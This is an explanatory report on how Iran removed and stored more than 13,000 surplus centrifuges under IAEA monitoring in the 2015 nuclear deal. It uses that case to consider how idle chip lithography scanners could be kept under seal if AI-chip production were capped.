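# Storing surplus chipmaking machines under international seal: what Iran's stored centrifuges show

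## Centrifuges, scanners and the reason to store them

States that agree to limit how much of something they produce must also decide what to do with the machines they no longer need. Iran and six other states had to decide this in the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran took more than 13,000 surplus centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, out of service and stored them at its Natanz site, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored them. States would face the same decision if they capped the production of AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. Chipmakers would then own more lithography scanners, the machines that print circuits onto silicon, than the cap allowed them to run. Writers on AI governance have proposed such caps, but apparently none has worked out how to keep idle scanners under seal.

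### How centrifuges enrich uranium

Natural uranium is almost all U-238, with only 0.7 per cent U-235, the slightly lighter isotope that reactors and bombs split to release energy. Reactor fuel typically needs 3 to 5 per cent U-235 and a weapon 80 to 95 per cent, according to Oelrich and Barzashka's *How a Centrifuge Works*. Because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, enrichment plants separate them by weight.

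Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feed it into a tube, the rotor, which can spin at more than 60,000 revolutions a minute. The spinning pushes molecules containing U-238 slightly closer to the wall than those containing U-235. This separation is very small, so designers also make the gas circulate along the length of the rotor, for instance by heating one end. The flow along the wall carries U-238 towards one end, and the flow along the axis carries U-235 towards the other. Separate tubes then draw off a slightly enriched stream and a slightly depleted one.

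One centrifuge enriches uranium only a little and handles only a little gas, so operators pipe many together into a cascade. In Iran, a cascade typically held 164 to 174 machines. Centrifuges working in parallel form a stage; the enriched gas goes on to the next stage, and the depleted gas goes back for another pass. Oelrich and Barzashka point out that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and only the piping between them has to change. An agreement that stored the machines but left the pipes in place would therefore lose part of its value.

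Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Separative work, in the definition given in exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, is the effort a plant needs to split uranium of a given U-235 content into a richer fraction and a poorer one. The calculation assigns each stream a value per kilogram that depends on its U-235 fraction, x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

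SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, the waste and the feed, and p, w and f are their U-235 fractions. Suppose a state wants 25 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to 90 per cent, and leaves 0.3 per cent U-235 in the waste. Starting from natural uranium, it needs about 5,400 SWU. Starting from uranium already at 3.67 per cent, it needs about 1,900 SWU, because nearly two-thirds of the work goes into enriching natural uranium to reactor grade. Limits on centrifuges therefore do little without limits on the stock of enriched uranium.

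A centrifuge's capacity is the number of SWU it delivers in a year. Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. It roughly equals the SWU required divided by the combined capacity of all the machines running. "Enough" usually means the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg of U-235. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as *Uranium*, a chapter in an early assessment of the Iran deal, notes, because a bomb could in theory use less.

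Breakout time is better read as a measure of capacity than as a forecast. It covers only the production of the uranium. Making the metal core, assembling the weapon and fitting it to a missile would take several more months or longer, and Iran would probably not run such a risk for a single untested bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. The one-year estimate for Iran counted only declared plants, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). A State Department official told the same researchers that breakout had been a useful metric for structuring the negotiations.

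### The 2015 deal in outline

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union's foreign policy chief. The text in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015) limited Iran for ten years to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model, installed for enrichment at Natanz, and required it to store the excess under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran could also hold no more than 300 kg of UF6, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent. These limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time to about a year, from two or three months in 2015 according to *Uranium*. The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had carried out the required steps (Rauf, *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*). The United States announced its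 withdrawal in May 2018. From July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding the limits, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the deal's extra monitoring. By March 2022, US officials put the breakout time at as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The deal is now effectively dead. US and Israeli strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since, as *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November. The deal also has no legal bearing on other technologies, because the parties wrote into it that it should set no precedent for any other state. It is useful for chipmaking as a practical example of an arrangement that put thousands of working machines into monitored storage and broke down some years later.

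### What a scanner does

Chipmakers build chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer they deposit a material, coat it with a light-sensitive film, print a pattern on the film, develop it and etch away the excess material. The scanner, which prints the pattern, is essentially a projector, according to ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the scanner market. Light picks up the pattern from a blueprint four times larger than the intended circuit, and the optics shrink that pattern onto the wafer. The scanner then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the pattern again.

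The smallest feature that a scanner can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the size of the feature, λ the wavelength of the light, NA the numerical aperture (how well the optics gather and focus light) and k1 a factor for the rest of the process. The most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres (nm). They reach an NA of 1.35 by projecting the light through a layer of water between lens and wafer, a technique called immersion, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nm, with an NA of 0.33 or, in the newest models, 0.55. With the same k1, an EUV scanner with an NA of 0.33 can print features about 3.5 times smaller than an immersion DUV scanner, and the newest models can print them nearly six times smaller.

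EUV light is hard to make and steer. Almost every material absorbs it, so the scanner guides it with mirrors instead of lenses. The light comes from droplets of molten tin, which lasers flatten and then vaporise 50,000 times a second (ASML, *Light and lasers*). An EUV scanner contains more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026, *The Lithography Loophole*).

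An advanced chip passes through scanners many times. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps for a chip of the 7 nm class, the generation at which Chinese firms now make AI processors. An EUV scanner can print a critical layer in one exposure. Without EUV, chipmakers split the pattern of each of the dozen or so critical layers across two to four DUV exposures, a method known as multi-patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres, who argue for tighter export controls on China, estimate that this takes one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer. The method is slow and expensive, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used it to make the 7 nm chips it sold in 2022, without any EUV machines. Plants that own EUV scanners also need DUV machines for many of the layers. A cap that sealed only EUV scanners would still let chipmakers make advanced chips by the slower DUV method.

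The closest equivalent to SWU for a scanner is the number of wafer passes it can complete in a year. Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical maximum for a current immersion DUV machine at 2.4 million. ASML's NXE:3800E, an EUV scanner, would complete about 1.9 million if it ran nonstop at its specified rate of 220 wafers an hour, though one EUV pass can replace several DUV passes. Like SWU, this measure doesn't show what the capacity is used for. A chip plant, or fab, can use the same scanner for phone processors or AI chips by changing the blueprint and the process around it, much as an enrichment plant can change its product by changing the pipes.

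ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV scanners, and its only competitor in advanced DUV is Nikon of Japan. ASML shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion DUV systems in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon plans to undercut ASML on price*. Nikon has an immersion model, the NSR-S636E, which Nikon's *Introducing the NSR-S333F ArF Scanner* (2025) calls its flagship, but the company sold no immersion scanners in its 2026 financial year, according to Bits&Chips' *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*.

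### Why store machines at all

A cap on output does little to limit a state that can quickly bring idle capacity back into use. Suppose a state would need 12 months to make some forbidden quantity with the machines it may run, and has twice that number in storage. It would need four months if all the stored machines came back on the first day, six if they took three months to return, and eight if they took six months. These figures are illustrative and ignore breakdowns and existing stocks, but critics of the Iran deal were concerned about this kind of effect. According to *Uranium*, some non-government experts argued that Iran could shorten the year it would need by a few months or more if it reinstalled stored centrifuges, improved their performance, rearranged its cascades and built up extra enriched uranium.

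Destroying the surplus would remove that danger, and the deal was harsher elsewhere, requiring Iran to fill the core vessel of its Arak reactor with concrete. But owners have good reasons to resist. Iran had negotiated a plan to expand its enrichment into a commercial programme once the limits eased. Chipmakers would give up machines that hold their value for decades. About 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and many owners sell the ones they no longer need. ASML (2026) itself sold 27 used systems in 2025, alongside 300 new ones.

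A state may also want to store its machines rather than scrap them in case the agreement fails. The United States left the Iran deal less than three years after concluding it, and a state that had scrapped its machines by then would have had none to put back into use. A government considering a cap on AI chips would probably reason the same way about its scanners. However, stored machines would be just as useful to a state that was planning to leave the agreement.

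Storage is a compromise between these interests. The owner keeps the machine but cannot use it, and the other parties get some warning if the owner takes it back. How useful storage is depends on detection, restart time and control of replacements.

Detection here means how soon inspectors would learn that someone had opened a store or moved a machine. A seal gives evidence of tampering only afterwards, and only to an inspector who can examine it or receive its signal; it does not prevent the tampering. The expectation that the IAEA would quickly notice a breakout at a declared plant in Iran depended on access that Iran could, and later did, reduce.

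Restart time is the time from breaking the seal to the first usable product, whether enriched uranium or finished chips. Other states have that time, minus the delay in detection, to respond. If a machine can be producing again within days, even prompt detection leaves them very little time. Chipmaking adds a delay, since ASML says a blank wafer can take up to six months to become a finished chip, although a fab with half-made wafers waiting could shorten it.

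Sealing known machines achieves little if the owner can build or buy others. Iran made its own centrifuges, so the deal largely suspended production of new IR-1s for ten years and placed rotors and bellows, two key centrifuge components, under surveillance for twenty. Even so, in June 2025 Iran declared a further enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). New scanners should be easier to control because only two companies make the advanced ones. Used scanners are harder to control because they change hands, and Fedasiuk and Torres put the number of immersion DUV machines already in China at several hundred. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable list of existing machines before a count of the sealed ones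 was much use.

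## Switched off, stored, disabled or destroyed: the degrees of taking a machine out of use

Iran took equipment out of use in several ways under the 2015 deal, including moving centrifuges into storage. The technical terms in *Annex I* (text from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service) also required Iran to leave some centrifuges in place but switched off, disable one cascade where it stood, build later models without rotors at first and fill a reactor vessel with concrete. These measures differ in how much work it takes to reverse them, what an inspector can check and what the owner gives up.

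### From idle to destroyed

The mildest measure was to leave centrifuges in place without uranium. It applied at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant near the city of Qom, where Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in six cascades. Iran planned to convert two cascades, in a joint project with Russia, to make stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of elements used in medicine and industry. Under paragraph 46.2, the other four cascades, about 700 machines, stayed in place with almost all their equipment. Two of these four had to stop spinning immediately, and two could keep spinning without uranium until the isotope project was ready. On 16 January 2016, two were idle and two were still spinning, according to the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016).

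To restart an idle cascade at Fordow, Iran would have had to bring the rotors back up to speed and feed in uranium gas. It would first have had to move the gas there, because the deal barred nuclear material from the plant for 15 years. Iran had also removed the pipes that could link these cascades in pairs, an arrangement it had used to enrich uranium to higher levels more efficiently.

An inspector in the hall can tell whether rotors are turning, but only on the day of the visit, and cameras only partly fill the gap between visits. At Iran's enrichment plants, they covered the points where gas entered and left a cascade but not the pipes inside it, according to *Centrifuge Cascades and a Final Deal with Iran* (2014), a report by a task force of the Jewish Institute for National Security Affairs in Washington. The task force warned that Iran could rearrange a dormant cascade without automatic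 detection. The deal narrowed this gap at Fordow by giving inspectors daily access on request.

The owner of an idle machine loses little besides its output, although stopping a centrifuge can damage it. When Iran shut down a cascade of IR-1 centrifuges in 2003, about a third of them broke, according to *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran* (Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, 2014). The paper notes that Iran's early practices were poor. For example, workers handled rotors with bare hands, which caused corrosion. Albright and his colleagues expected far less breakage if Iran took more care.

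Most of the surplus machines went into monitored storage at Natanz, together with their piping. A stored centrifuge still works, but the owner has to carry it back, mount it, reconnect the pipes and test the cascade before using it to enrich uranium again. Inspectors can count the stored machines in one room and see that the floor where they used to stand is empty. The owner keeps the machines but loses their output while they are in storage.

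Iran also had a pilot plant at Natanz for testing centrifuges, and paragraph 41 set different terms for two full IR-1 cascades there. Iran emptied the line that held Cascade 6, put the machines and pipes into storage and left the floor free for later research. It left Cascade 1 standing but made it inoperable. Workers took out the rotors, injected epoxy resin, which sets hard, into the gas pipes, and removed the controls and the electrical systems for vacuum, power and cooling.

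To run Cascade 1 again, Iran would have needed to refit rotors, controls and wiring. It would probably have needed new pipes too, since replacing them is likely to be easier than cleaning out the hardened resin. Inspectors could confirm that the casings were empty and the pipes blocked, and Iran could hardly have reversed all this unnoticed between two visits. The rotors could be reused, and the IAEA kept a count of Iran's rotor tubes.

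Paragraph 63 allowed Iran to make up to 200 new IR-6 and 200 new IR-8 centrifuges a year, both more advanced models, from the end of the deal's eighth year, but without rotors until the end of year ten. Iran could have built up to 800 of these incomplete machines, which it would have stored above ground at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. Before running one, it would have needed time to produce, fit and balance a rotor. An inspector could easily check that a machine had no rotor, but would also have needed to know that Iran was not making rotors somewhere else. Nobody learned how well this would have worked, because Iran broke away from the deal's limits years before year eight ended in January 2024.

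Only the reactor at Arak permanently lost a major part. Its core vessel, the calandria, is a tank with about 175 channels for fuel and control rods. Albright and colleagues estimated that the reactor could have made up to about nine kilograms of plutonium a year with this vessel, and they wanted Iran to make the vessel unusable or send it abroad. Under paragraph 3, Iran removed the vessel, filled its openings with concrete and kept it in the country. Iran could not have reused it and would have had to build another.

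In return for Iran's concessions at Arak, the other parties promised to help it build a redesigned reactor that would produce much less plutonium, so Iran was giving up one design rather than the whole project. The concrete in the vessel also made inspection simpler. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that the vessel was not usable for a future nuclear application, and that finding would remain true even if inspectors never came back. The milder measures needed continued checking, so their value depended on whether Iran kept allowing it.

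### The dispute over "dismantling"

The parties reached these terms after a long argument about what to do with Iran's surplus centrifuges. When they began negotiating a full agreement in February 2014, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, and roughly 10,000 of them were enriching uranium. An interim agreement had frozen those numbers.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, demanded that Iran dismantle everything that could help it build a bomb, including both its enrichment plants. Eighty-three US senators wrote to President Obama that a deal must "dismantle Iran's nuclear weapons program", a phrase that left unclear whether Iran could keep any enrichment. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, had already told CNN in January that his country would not destroy any centrifuges.

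Part of the disagreement was over what "dismantle" meant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The "Dismantlement" SNAFU* (2014) disputed a columnist's claim that a model agreement proved Iran must dismantle 15,000 machines. David Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, had proposed the model, which would have let Iran run about 4,000 centrifuges. Iran would have had to switch off the rest, disable them so that restarting took at least a month, and store them under IAEA supervision, as spares or until they were destroyed. Depending on the definition, Iran might not have had to dismantle anything. The Center concluded that a good agreement was possible without destroying centrifuges.

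Robert Einhorn, a former member of the US negotiating team, argued in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014), a Brookings study, that eliminating Iran's capability was neither achievable nor necessary. Iran had the knowledge, materials and money to build a bomb, so it could rebuild its sensitive plants even if it dismantled them all. Destroying them would only make rebuilding take longer. He also thought that no Iranian government could win domestic support for a ban on enrichment. US officials feared that if they insisted on one, their partners would blame them for the deadlock and stop enforcing sanctions. Einhorn thought a deal should deter Iran by ensuring that others would detect a breakout early and have time to stop it. In *Inflection Point*, Kahl also warned against holding out for complete dismantling.

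This argument is persuasive on the question of knowledge, which no agreement can remove. But it leaves open how much time a given measure would buy, and on that point Albright and colleagues were stricter. They accepted that Iran would keep some centrifuges, and judged each proposal by the breakout time it allowed and by three further tests:

- **Reversibility.** Returning to the earlier, unlimited situation should take years, not months.
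- **Stability.** The terms should not invite constant accusations of cheating or require endless action to stay in compliance.
- **Verifiability.** Iran should accept binding transparency that gave the IAEA early warning.

They rejected any plan to leave surplus centrifuges installed because it failed these tests. They had tried to design ways to disable the machines in place, but estimated that Iran could reverse the disabling steps in two to three months of hard work, perhaps less. No one had disabled a centrifuge plant under an agreement before. The nearest precedent was North Korea, which had disabled plutonium facilities at Yongbyon and then reversed many of the steps faster than expected.

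They preferred dismantling the surplus and storing at least the important parts abroad. If the machines were stored in Iran, they worried, Iran might break the seals and truck them to a secret plant, or openly reinstall some at a declared plant during a quarrel over the deal. They considered the secret plant more dangerous, but expected a milder international response to open reinstallation because Iran would not appear to be racing for a bomb.

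Others were more relaxed about storage. In July, Gareth Porter's Our World article *US Demand for Deep Centrifuge Cut Is a Diplomatic Ploy* suggested that Iran could keep 10,000 centrifuges running, reduce its stock of enriched uranium to zero and put under IAEA seal the 9,000 machines it had never operated. That would not have cut Iran's working capacity, so it fell far short of what Albright and colleagues wanted.

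### Disconnecting the pipes

In September 2014 US officials were considering a different compromise, in which Iran would leave its centrifuges in place but remove many of the pipes connecting them, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Hopes Face-Saving Plan Offers a Path to a Nuclear Pact* (2014). Iranian leaders could then say that they had not given up their machines, while the United States could say that Iran would need longer to make material for a bomb, as experts at US nuclear laboratories had advised. Einhorn told the newspaper that the plan would be credible only if it kept Iran from restoring operations for a considerable time.

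How quickly Iran could restart the cascades depended on what "disconnect" meant. The JINSA task force wrote that if Iran only shut off the pipes, it might be able to reactivate the cascades almost instantly. If it removed the pipes, reinstalling and testing them could take from several days to several months.

That range came from unnamed experts and rested on little evidence. Iran had taken one or two days to remove the links between two pairs of cascades at Fordow under the interim agreement. But a cascade has at least ten times as many pipes inside it as there are between cascades, and refitting pipes is not simply the reverse of removing them. The task force calculated that Iran would have to disconnect all but about 12 to 24 of the 60 cascades it was running to stretch breakout time to between six months and a year.

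The task force also objected to the plan on political grounds, arguing that US officials had said Iran must dismantle significant parts of its programme, and that accepting less would make later American threats to punish violations less believable. It did think that physically removing the pipes would help verification, provided that inspectors constantly supervised the place where Iran kept them.

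Some members of Congress seem to have thought that disconnecting centrifuges was the whole American offer. Davenport and Kimball, in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Talks Alert, September 25*, replied that it was probably one of several elements. The outcome would also depend on how many centrifuges kept running, how efficient they were, how much enriched uranium Iran held, and how and where it stored the idle machines and parts. Iran's foreign ministry had neither accepted nor dismissed the idea of disconnecting centrifuges.

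By December the negotiators appeared to be moving towards removal and monitored storage. Albright (2014), in *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, told a US Senate committee that Iran should ideally destroy the surplus, and doubted that storage alone could hold Iran back for six to twelve months. His institute had found no method of disabling the plants, including removing the pipework, that would take Iran six months or more to reverse. He therefore suggested that Iran disable the cascades and also destroy a few carefully chosen items, such as valves and pressure or flow gauges. Iran had bought much of this equipment abroad in breach of export controls or sanctions.

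### Why both sides could accept storage

The final text required Iran to remove the surplus centrifuges and their pipes, but not to damage them. Even the valves and pressure gauges went into storage. The United States and its partners were better served by removal than by disconnection, because Iran would have to reinstall the machines as well as the piping. Removal also made inspection easier, since inspectors could monitor stored equipment instead of checking thousands of connections in a working plant.

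Iran kept its centrifuges and could use the stored IR-1s to replace machines that failed. It could also expect to need some of the equipment again when the limits eased. Perhaps as important, storage let each government describe the result in its own terms. A US government statement of January 2017, reproduced by USIP (2017), said that Iran had been required to "dismantle two-thirds of its centrifuges". Iranian leaders could say, just as truthfully, that they had not destroyed the stored machines.

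Under the compromise, Iran could not have emptied the store unnoticed while monitoring continued, but nothing in the terms suggested that reinstalling the centrifuges would take the years that Albright and colleagues had wanted. The deal partly made up for this by also limiting Iran's enriched uranium, which lengthened breakout time whatever happened to the centrifuges.

### A complete machine without one essential part

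The categories become less clear if an owner stores a machine in one place and one of its essential parts in another. The machine is undamaged, so it seems to be in storage, but it cannot run without the part, so it is also disabled. Iran might even have considered it destroyed. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia, the Iranians felt that losing possession of any vital component they could not readily replace amounted to destroying the centrifuge.

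Which description fits depends on who holds the part and how quickly the owner could get another one. As a rough rule:

Restart time = the shorter of (time to recover the part) and (time to replace it) + time to refit and test the machine

Suppose a removed part takes six months to replace and two weeks to refit. If the original is in a sealed room on site, the owner can run the machine again in little more than two weeks. Breaking the seal would alert inspectors but would not slow the owner down. If the part is in another country that refuses to return it, the delay grows to six and a half months. An owner who can neither make nor buy a replacement cannot run the machine until the other country returns the part. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Iran could see storage abroad as destruction while its opponents saw it as a precaution.

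Iran made its own rotors, so keeping them apart from the machines would achieve little if a workshop could supply new ones. This is presumably why the surveillance of rotors and bellows under *Annex I* also covered the equipment for making them. Inspectors have to count parts as carefully as machines, since a single spare part can bring any machine of the same type back into use.

Another way to disable the centrifuges would have been to remove their electronics. Albright and colleagues examined a plan in which Iran would stop the centrifuges, pump out the uranium gas and send the control panels, power supplies, frequency converters and wiring to a monitored store elsewhere. The centrifuges would stay in place under vacuum to protect them from corrosion. Albright's team thought the plan should take at least a few months to reverse.

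An owner can also store all the parts separately and never assemble the machine. *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, 2014) proposed this for Iran's next generation of centrifuges. Iran could make components for perhaps 10,000 of them and keep these under IAEA supervision, without balancing the machines or preparing the piping. The paper estimated that Iran would then need at least six months to get the first thousand running. The delay would come from the work of assembly, so it would not depend on withholding any one part from Iran, but it would shrink if Iran trained more people to do that work.

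Unlike Iran, a chipmaker buys its machines and cannot make their most specialised parts. Withholding one removable part could therefore keep a scanner out of use for much longer than a missing rotor would keep an IR-1 out of use, if the manufacturer refused to supply another and the owner had no spare.

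## How surplus centrifuges were removed and stored at Natanz

Under the 2015 deal, Iran put its surplus centrifuges and the pipes, valves and power electronics they needed into a single store, inside the plant where most of the centrifuges had been installed. A few paragraphs in Annex I of the deal set out what Iran had to remove, where it had to keep it, what it could take out again and how long the IAEA could monitor it.

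### What went into the store

The main plant at Natanz, the Fuel Enrichment Plant, is underground and has two production halls. Iran planned Hall A for about 25,000 centrifuges in 144 cascades, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015). By 18 October 2015, when the deal took effect, Iran had installed 90 cascades of IR-1s there and six of IR-2ms, a later model with roughly four times the output. It had prepared the other 48 cascade positions but left them empty. It had not given the IAEA a design for Hall B, which became the store for surplus centrifuges.

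Iran could keep 5,060 IR-1s in 30 cascades. Paragraph 29 of the EEAS text required it to move all other centrifuges, including every IR-2m, to Hall B, along with much of the equipment that had served them. This included the pipes that carried UF6 through each cascade, with their valves and pressure transducers (sensors that turn gas pressure into an electrical signal). It also included the frequency inverters, which supply the high-frequency current the centrifuge motors need to spin fast enough. Iran also had to store the equipment from an unused withdrawal station, the place where operators collect the gas coming out of the cascades.

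Iran also removed and stored much of the pilot plant at Natanz. It could keep testing one cascade of 164 IR-2ms and another of 164 IR-4s, also a later model, until at least the end of November 2015. It then had to move both to Hall B.

The terms for Fordow were stricter. EEAS's *Annex V*, which set out the deal's timetable, divided the work there into two stages. Before it received sanctions relief, Iran had to remove two cascades from the wing it would go on using. It also had to remove all the centrifuges, pipes, inverters, and gas feed and withdrawal stations from the other wing. It then had a year to remove the electrical cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps, along with the blocks on which the centrifuges had stood in the emptied wing. Iran had to move all this equipment to Hall B, except for some pipework that stayed in a monitored store at Fordow. That pipework came from the two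 cascades Iran was converting to make stable isotopes.

The list for Natanz omits cabling, control cabinets and mounting blocks, so Iran could apparently leave them in Hall A. Annex I gives no reason for this difference from Fordow, but two are plausible. The ban on enrichment at Fordow was to last 15 years, while the cap on centrifuges at Natanz was to last only ten. Fordow was also harder to attack, because its fortifications could withstand most airstrikes (Chin and Lincy, 2017, *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*).

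Under paragraph 70, the IAEA could monitor the store continuously for 15 years, until January 2031, using seals, cameras and visits. It had to verify that the equipment was still there and that Iran used it only to replace failed centrifuges. The monitoring would have outlasted the cap by five years. According to Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2016), Iran's unpublished long-term plan included more cascades of IR-2ms and IR-4s during that period, in years 11 to 13. That would explain why Iran wanted to keep machines it could not use for a decade.

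Read literally, paragraph 70 would have kept the stored IR-2ms out of those new cascades until 2031. No one had to resolve the conflict, because Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021. The IAEA (2025) lists checks on stored centrifuges among the monitoring it lost.

### Ninety days of removal

Iran had a strong reason to work quickly. Under *Annex V*, the United States and the European Union would lift their main nuclear sanctions only when the IAEA had verified that Iran had taken the required steps. The timetable set no date for this, so Iran could get sanctions relief earlier by completing those steps sooner.

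Iran started on 18 October 2015 and by 15 November had moved 4,112 IR-1s and 160 IR-2ms from Hall A to Hall B. Albright's institute, in an analysis in The Iran Primer's *UN* (2015), calculated a rate of about 147 IR-1s a day but only six IR-2ms. IR-1 removal was going faster than expected, and the institute estimated that Iran would finish removing them from Natanz in another month and a half. At Fordow, Iran took out 258 IR-1s, about nine a day according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* (2015), and left them in the hall for the time being.

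The institute suggested that the IR-2ms were coming out slowly either because Iran was handling them more carefully or because it had only just started on them. Iran's later pace makes the second explanation more likely. On 15 November it still had 848 IR-2ms to remove, which at six a day would have taken until April. It finished by 16 January 2016, so it must have averaged about 14 a day, more than twice the earlier rate. It may also have put more workers on the job, but either way the machines could be removed faster than they were at first.

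None of the centrifuges Iran removed in the first month had been enriching uranium, according to *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* (Davenport, 2015). The 9,156 IR-1s that Iran had been using at the main plant were all still in place in mid-November, so it had not yet reduced the capacity it was using.

Iran also began with the steps it could most easily undo. On 21 October its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ruled out removing the core of the Arak reactor or shipping enriched uranium abroad until the IAEA closed its inquiry into Iran's alleged past work on nuclear weapons. The IAEA was due to report on the inquiry by 15 December. Ariane Tabatabai, an academic who had followed the negotiations, told Davenport that Khamenei was posturing, partly to keep conservative factions on board. In the meantime, Iran put the centrifuges at Natanz into storage.

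Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of the work at Fordow. The head of the parliament's commission on the deal said in early November that it had stopped until the IAEA reported. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on 15 November that it was under way, according to the Arms Control Association.

On 16 January 2016, 90 days after Iran started, the IAEA confirmed that all the surplus equipment from the main plant was in Hall B and that Iran had taken the surplus centrifuges and pipework out of the two wings at Fordow. The second stage at Fordow took almost all of the following year. The IAEA (2017) announced that it had verified the completed transfer to Natanz on 15 January 2017, a day before the deadline.

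### Where the figure of 13,000 comes from

Accounts of the deal, such as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's, usually say that Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, or two-thirds of the total. Subtracting the numbers that Iran could leave in place from the IAEA's counts of installed machines on 18 October 2015 gives this figure.

| Plant and model | Installed | Allowed to stay | Removed |
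|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz main plant, IR-1 | 15,420 | 5,060 | 10,360 |
| Natanz main plant, IR-2m | 1,008 | 0 | 1,008 |
| Fordow, IR-1 | 2,710 | 1,044 | 1,666 |
| Total | 19,138 | 6,104 | 13,034 |

The table leaves out the pilot plant, which in mid-November still held 164 IR-4s and 162 IR-2ms in the two cascades that Iran had to store, and another 164 IR-1s in Cascade 6. Adding these 490 machines brings the total to 13,524, which agrees with the Arms Control Association's figure of about 13,500. A few dozen smaller test machines could change the total slightly. Chin and Lincy's rounded figures, about 11,000 from the main plant and 2,000 from Fordow, give a similar total of 13,000 but overstate Fordow's share.

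Working capacity fell by less than two-thirds. Across the main plant and Fordow, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from 9,852 to 5,060, or by just under half. Before the deal, 54 of the IR-1 cascades at the main plant were enriching uranium. Iran kept 30 of them and removed the 4,096 machines in the rest. The other 6,264 IR-1s removed from Hall A and all the IR-2ms had been idle, and the 1,666 machines from Fordow had apparently never held uranium. More than two-thirds of the machines in the table's last column were spare capacity when the deal took effect.

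Spare capacity still mattered, because Iran could have used it in a breakout. If an IR-2m does the work of four IR-1s, the 13,034 stored machines were equivalent to about 16,000 IR-1s, more than three times what Iran was allowed to run. This is an upper estimate, because the IAEA's figures count all installed machines, whether or not they worked, and IR-1s break easily.

### One machine out for each that failed

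Iran could take centrifuges out of Hall B to replace IR-1s that had failed or suffered damage, one for one and only with the same type. Under paragraph 30, the IAEA had to confirm that a machine had failed before Iran removed it. Otherwise Iran could have reported working machines as broken and built up a reserve outside the store. The rule also told inspectors how many machines they should find:

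IR-1s in storage = IR-1s originally stored − confirmed failures replaced + new IR-1s added

A lower count would have meant that machines were missing.

Iran made no new IR-1s. For ten years, paragraph 62 allowed it to make them only if its stock fell to 500 or below. Even then, it could make them no faster than existing machines were failing on average, and could not take the stock above 500. The stock was so large that it never fell to 500.

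Iran's use of the store varied from quarter to quarter. According to the IAEA, Iran took out no replacement centrifuges in the months up to late May 2016, then 96 by September. The IAEA recorded 48 more in its November report, 124 in its February 2017 report and 48 in its June report. It recorded none in the quarter to May 2018 (IAEA, 2018) and 34 in the next quarter.

The four reports from September 2016 to June 2017 cover about a year and record 316 replacements in total, roughly 6 per cent of the 5,060 machines in use. At that rate, Iran would have used about 3,200 machines over the ten years of the cap, a quarter of the roughly 12,200 IR-1s it had in storage. Bringing the stock down to 500 would have taken 37 years. The failure rate might have risen as the machines aged, but the need for spares can hardly explain why Iran kept so many.

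The need for spares does not explain the stored IR-2ms. Iran had no IR-2m cascade to maintain under the deal, and the replacement rule covered only IR-1s. The more than 1,100 IR-2ms, counting those from the pilot plant, had almost no permitted use during the cap apart from mechanical tests on one or two machines at a time. A store with only a realistic number of spares would have been much smaller and held no advanced machines.

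The IAEA also tracked small movements of equipment. In spring 2016 Iran took two IR-1 rotors from the store to a monitored workshop to test them for making stable isotopes. Paragraph 50 allowed such testing at monitored workshops, even though the rotors were not being used as replacements. The IAEA reported the move in a footnote and gave the tests' start date, 7 June, in its next report.

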